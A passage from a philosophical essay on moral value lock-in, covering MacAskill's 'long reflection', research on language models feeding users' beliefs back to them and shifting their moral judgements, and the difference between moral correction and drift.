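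Schliesser's own main objection, in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), is political. He complains that MacAskill speaks of what "we" should do about humanity's values although neither the living nor the unborn have authorized anyone to decide. He expects many people to find MacAskill's aims repugnant, and thinks it is very bad to implicate people in ends that violate their conscience. The complaint applies much more strongly to anyone who tried to lock values in, but it also makes it harder to say who may stop them.

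### Language models and their users

Values might also become locked in without anyone planning it. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) describe a loop in which a language model learns people's beliefs, passes them on to its users, and then learns from the users it has influenced. The same evidence counts twice because users treat the model as an independent source, though it partly repeats their own opinions, and developers treat users' preferences as independent of the model.

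In their mathematical version, N − 1 people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps taking measurements and combines them with the AI's report, while the AI combines the reports of all the people. Let *a* be the weight the AI gives each person's belief and *b* the weight each person gives the AI's, where 1 means as much weight as their own. If (N − 1) × *a* × *b* is at most 1, everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is more than 1, the probability of reaching the truth is zero, and in simulations the group grew more and more confident in a false answer. With 100 people, weights of 0.09 give a product of 0.81 and errors fade, while weights of 0.11 give 1.21 and errors build up. A billion users would not necessarily push the product above 1, because people tend to give each member less weight as a group grows.

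The theorem concerns a quantity with a true value, and a sentimentalist cannot simply assume that moral questions involve such a quantity. It applies more directly to the factual beliefs behind moral feelings, such as beliefs about how much a fish can suffer. If the loop locked in a belief that understated how much fish can suffer, people would care too little about fish even if there were nothing wrong with their sympathy.

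Qiu and colleagues also had 100 simulated people, each played by a small language model, repeatedly consult an "authority" that summed up the group's opinions. The opinions came from a Reddit forum, on topics such as whether population decline would benefit the young. On all four topics, the group's opinions clustered near one extreme by the end. Real people may change their minds less readily than these models, whose instructions told them how much to trust the authority.

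Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real people in WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They picked out concepts related to morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied these were in users' messages. If new versions feed users' ideas back to them, the trend in variety should bend downwards when a new version arrives. On their main measure, it did at all three dates they could test. But over the whole period, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When they followed heavy users individually, new versions were associated with less variety on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

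They call the evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred. They also measure the concepts people use, which don't directly show people's values. For example, a supporter and an opponent of the death penalty may use much the same concepts when they ask a chatbot about it.

The influence of models on people is easier to test. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) instructed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to reason either from moral rules or from overall welfare. Each of 124 people then discussed twenty dilemmas with one version. A harmful act would bring about the better outcome in only half of the dilemmas, so comparing answers across the two halves gives separate scores for attachment to rules and concern for welfare. People moved towards the principle of the version they had talked to. Immediately afterwards, the two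 groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in attachment to rules and 0.98 in concern for welfare. Two weeks later, when they answered alone, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73.

It is unfair to compare these numbers with the much smaller 0.08 that canvassers achieved on voters' doorsteps, because the two versions pushed people in opposite directions and Lyu and colleagues tested participants on the same dilemmas they had discussed. Some participants may have remembered their answers. Lyu and colleagues think people had taken the arguments to heart, which is possible, but a second set of answers can't show that. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that language models temporarily shifted people's value priorities towards personal concerns.

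In a second experiment, Lyu and colleagues asked 274 Americans about eleven new policies, including legal euthanasia, compulsory vaccination and restrictions on guns. Talking to the rule-based version strengthened people's attachment to rules, which was associated with less willingness to vote for any of the policies. The welfare-based version had no consistent effect. Since the policies appeal to different political camps, people seem to have become warier of active change in general. If the result holds up, a machine could help entrench the status quo without defending any particular part of it.

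*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared successive models in three families and found that the values in their answers form tighter clusters in later generations. The training that turns a raw model into an assistant also moves the cluster, so developers still have some choice about where it settles. They then have to decide whether it should stay there. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) points out that a model may represent a society's values correctly at one time, but those values may later change.

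Kenward and Sinclair (2021) raised this difficulty in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*, before chatbots were common. They argued that people prefer machines that share their moral judgements, so firms will build machines that reflect prevailing norms, and that people who rely on these machines will listen less to the minorities who have usually led moral reform. They compared the likely result with English employment law, where rules that once suited masters and servants remained in force under modern employers.

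They do not think engineers can solve this by programming more progressive values. Nobody has authorised engineers to choose among the many moralities that might count as progressive, and people tend to dismiss advice from anyone who seems to claim moral superiority. The participants who talked to GPT-4o were less resistant than this predicts, but they were discussing imaginary dilemmas rather than their own choices about flying or eating.

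*ProgressGym* (Qiu et al., 2024) proposed that models should follow moral change instead of copying the values of one period. Qiu and colleagues trained models on texts from nine centuries so that researchers could test methods for tracking, and even predicting, how values change. But a method that perfectly predicted the values of 2300 would predict any moral decline along with the improvements.

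### What lock-in would lose

Whether lock-in is a loss depends on what makes some values better than others. In the earlier comparison of three ages, people in 1700 accept slavery and killing animals for food, people in 2026 accept only killing animals, and people in an imagined 2300 accept neither but do accept leaving the helpless old to die. Suppose the people of 2026 could make their values permanent.

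Judged by a rigid standard tied to their present feelings, people who locked in their values would lose nothing, and lock-in would protect those values from later change. The slave traders of 1700 could have reasoned the same way. If they had locked in their values, slavery would still be legal, and by their own standard nothing would be wrong with that.

By a moving standard, whatever values the people of 2026 locked in would count as right for as long as they lasted. So would anything else that later people came to approve of. The standard therefore gives nobody a reason to lock values in or to leave them open. This is especially hard to accept if people can design their successors. MacAskill thinks a future dictator would not need to terrorise his subjects, because he could create subjects who endorsed him. On a moving standard, their endorsement would make his rule right, and he could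 make any cruelty permissible by creating people who did not mind it.

Suppose instead that values improve by correction, and that well-informed people who considered everyone affected would condemn all three practices. The values of 1700 are then right about one practice, and those of 2026 are right about two. Locking in the values of 2026 would preserve a mistake about animals. The people who locked them in would probably not notice what they were giving up, because they would have corrected any mistake they could see. If people can improve their values in more than one direction, lock-in would also commit everybody to one direction.

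A robust realist would describe the same loss as a failure to discover moral facts, and would worry even more about the starting point. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue that evolutionary debunking arguments, such as Street's, raise fundamental problems for aligning machines with human values. If natural selection shaped our values without regard to any independent truth, a machine that copied them faithfully would also copy the influence of selection.

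If human nature is fixed, as Hume held, lock-in would matter more, even though people's basic sentiments would stay the same anyway. Hume thought people became more humane because their laws, knowledge, trade and company changed while their passions did not. A permanent constitution that froze those circumstances would remove the source of that improvement. The Athenians Smith described kept abandoning infants long after hunger had stopped forcing them to, but other customs eventually replaced theirs. A machine that enforced such a custom could preserve it for as long as the machine lasted.

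If human sentiments stayed fixed, people under a cruel constitution might still pity its victims, and might reform it if the machinery enforcing it ever failed. But if its founders could also design their successors' feelings, they could remove that pity. Hume's assumption that nobody can change anything important in human nature would then no longer hold, and his standard would lose the constant it relies on.

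The date of a lock-in would also matter if Buchanan and Powell are right that threats narrow people's moral concern. MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to bring new weapons and social upheaval, which would give rulers strong reasons to secure their power. They would then be fixing values when people were likely to be unusually hostile to outsiders. The date makes some difference even in calmer times, since Americans' average bias was slightly higher in 2024 than in 2021 on every topic Project Implicit measured.

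### Values that drift

Leaving values open also has drawbacks. The people of 2300 are right about animals but have abandoned old people, so they are right about two practices out of three, as are the people of 2026. Anyone who cares about old people has a reason to want their protection to last. MacAskill grants that refusing to lock in one's values can look reckless if a fascist regime might later take power, but he points out that a fascist could make the same argument about the risk of liberal democracy.

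Values can drift without anyone learning anything, considering an argument, or changing their mind. Suppose that nine-tenths of a population care about animals and one-tenth do not, that children always share their parents' values, and that the indifferent group doubles each generation while the other stays the same size. After four generations, the ratio of those who care to those who do not is 9:16, so 64% of people are indifferent to animals. MacAskill reasonably says that a society's higher birth rate or faster economic growth does not make it morally superior.

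Hanson doubts that expert deliberation did much to change values in the past. If values change mostly through drift, lock-in would prevent fewer corrections than MacAskill fears. Hanson's doubt may not apply to every case, since the arguments available to each side helped predict which opinions gained ground in surveys. But people can respond to an argument about fairness without expert deliberation, and the surveys do not show how much respondents reflected.

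To compare the downsides, we need a way to tell correction from drift. Ammann's (2023) *1. Premise one* opens a series of essays on AI with the claim that values are malleable, and the next essay distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate changes in them. A sentimentalist can ask whether people can explain the change by something they have learned, which is also the test for a treatment that removes partiality. The growing majority in the example cannot, because they can only report that there are more of them.

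By this test, lock-in would prevent both corrections and corruptions, but it would rule out corrections permanently, while a society that left its values open could still reverse a corruption. Such a society might abandon the old in 2300 and resume caring for them in 2400. If it had locked in the values of 2026, it could never stop killing animals. The main exception is a drift that ends in lock-in, as would happen if the people of 2300 made their indifference to the old permanent. That possibility is the best reason for preserving some present values now.

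### Preserving the means of revision

MacAskill would rather preserve people's ability to revise their values than any particular set of values. In passages Hanson quotes from the book, MacAskill recommends free speech, cultural and political experiments, and limits on how dominant any one country can become. His ideal is a "long reflection", in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and spends centuries, if necessary, working out what a good future would be before it does anything irreversible. He admits this involves a "lock-in paradox", because people have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in.

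A government might try to make permanent either its present laws about who counts as property or everyone's right to give evidence, publish complaints and petition for a change in the law. Making the laws permanent in 1700 would have preserved slavery, whereas making the right permanent, if it had covered enslaved people, would have let others hear their testimony and given them a way to seek reform. Someone who suspects that her own age has faults as serious as those of 1700, but doesn't know what they are, therefore has good reason to prefer the right. Someone who is certain that her age has no such faults won't be persuaded by this comparison, but history gives her little justification for that certainty.

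Preserving the means of revision itself locks in a value, because it ranks persuasion above force and the chance to learn above the security of being right. Schliesser points out that promoting "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory" values, in MacAskill's phrase, differs from accepting deep disagreement, which includes tolerating people who are closed-minded and averse to moral risk. A believer who considers doubt a sin does not share these values, so MacAskill can't tell her that his proposal is neutral.

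He can tell her that it restricts her less than permanent rule by her opponents would. She doesn't have to read the complaints that others have a right to publish, and she may teach her children whatever she believes. She loses only the power to decide the matter for everyone who comes after her. But a long reflection would restrict her much more. If a world authority forbade her community to settle another planet until humanity had finished debating, she could fairly complain that other people were controlling her life because of their own doubts.

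A procedure can also apply to itself, which a particular value usually does not. People can use an amendment clause to amend the clause, and they can argue freely about whether to restrict free speech. This makes it hard to decide whether a majority may vote to abolish elections, since allowing it means one vote could remove the means of revision, while forbidding it puts elections permanently beyond revision. A compromise would let people abolish elections only by two votes a generation apart, so that those who had lived with the proposal could still reject it. This delay would also work against lock-in escape velocity, since it would stop a temporary government from extending its own term before its opponents could act.

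Hanson also warns that an authority strong enough to enforce such rules, limiting competition and guaranteeing centuries of debate, would be strong enough to lock in its own values. He thinks MacAskill overlooked this risk. Dividing enforcement among many courts and countries would make a takeover harder, but it would also allow more of the competition that MacAskill fears aggressive ideologies might win. Nobody knows enough about future technology to say exactly how to balance these two dangers.

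For a sentimentalist, procedures are not enough to correct moral mistakes. Darwin's intelligent hive-bees could hold free debates and regular elections and still kill their brothers, if none of them felt anything for the victims. Slaveholders could debate for centuries without correcting their mistake if the enslaved had no voice and nobody in the debate tried to imagine their situation. People who want their successors to be able to correct them have to preserve the capacity for sympathy and some way of learning what life is like for those who cannot speak for themselves. Preserving these locks in more than a procedure would, but much less than a code of conduct, since people with ordinary sympathy have held very different moral views.

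Anyone who designed new minds would have to decide how strongly those minds should feel for strangers, for animals and for their own offspring, and each choice would favour some later values over others. Dale and Saad recommend a parliamentary approach to giving machines values. In the usual version of that idea, several moral outlooks share influence as parties do in a parliament, so that no single outlook controls every decision. This is safer than choosing one outlook, but somebody still has to decide how much influence each one gets. If that allocation can never change, it locks in the range of opinions that the designers thought worth representing, and a view that had no supporters in their time could never gain influence.
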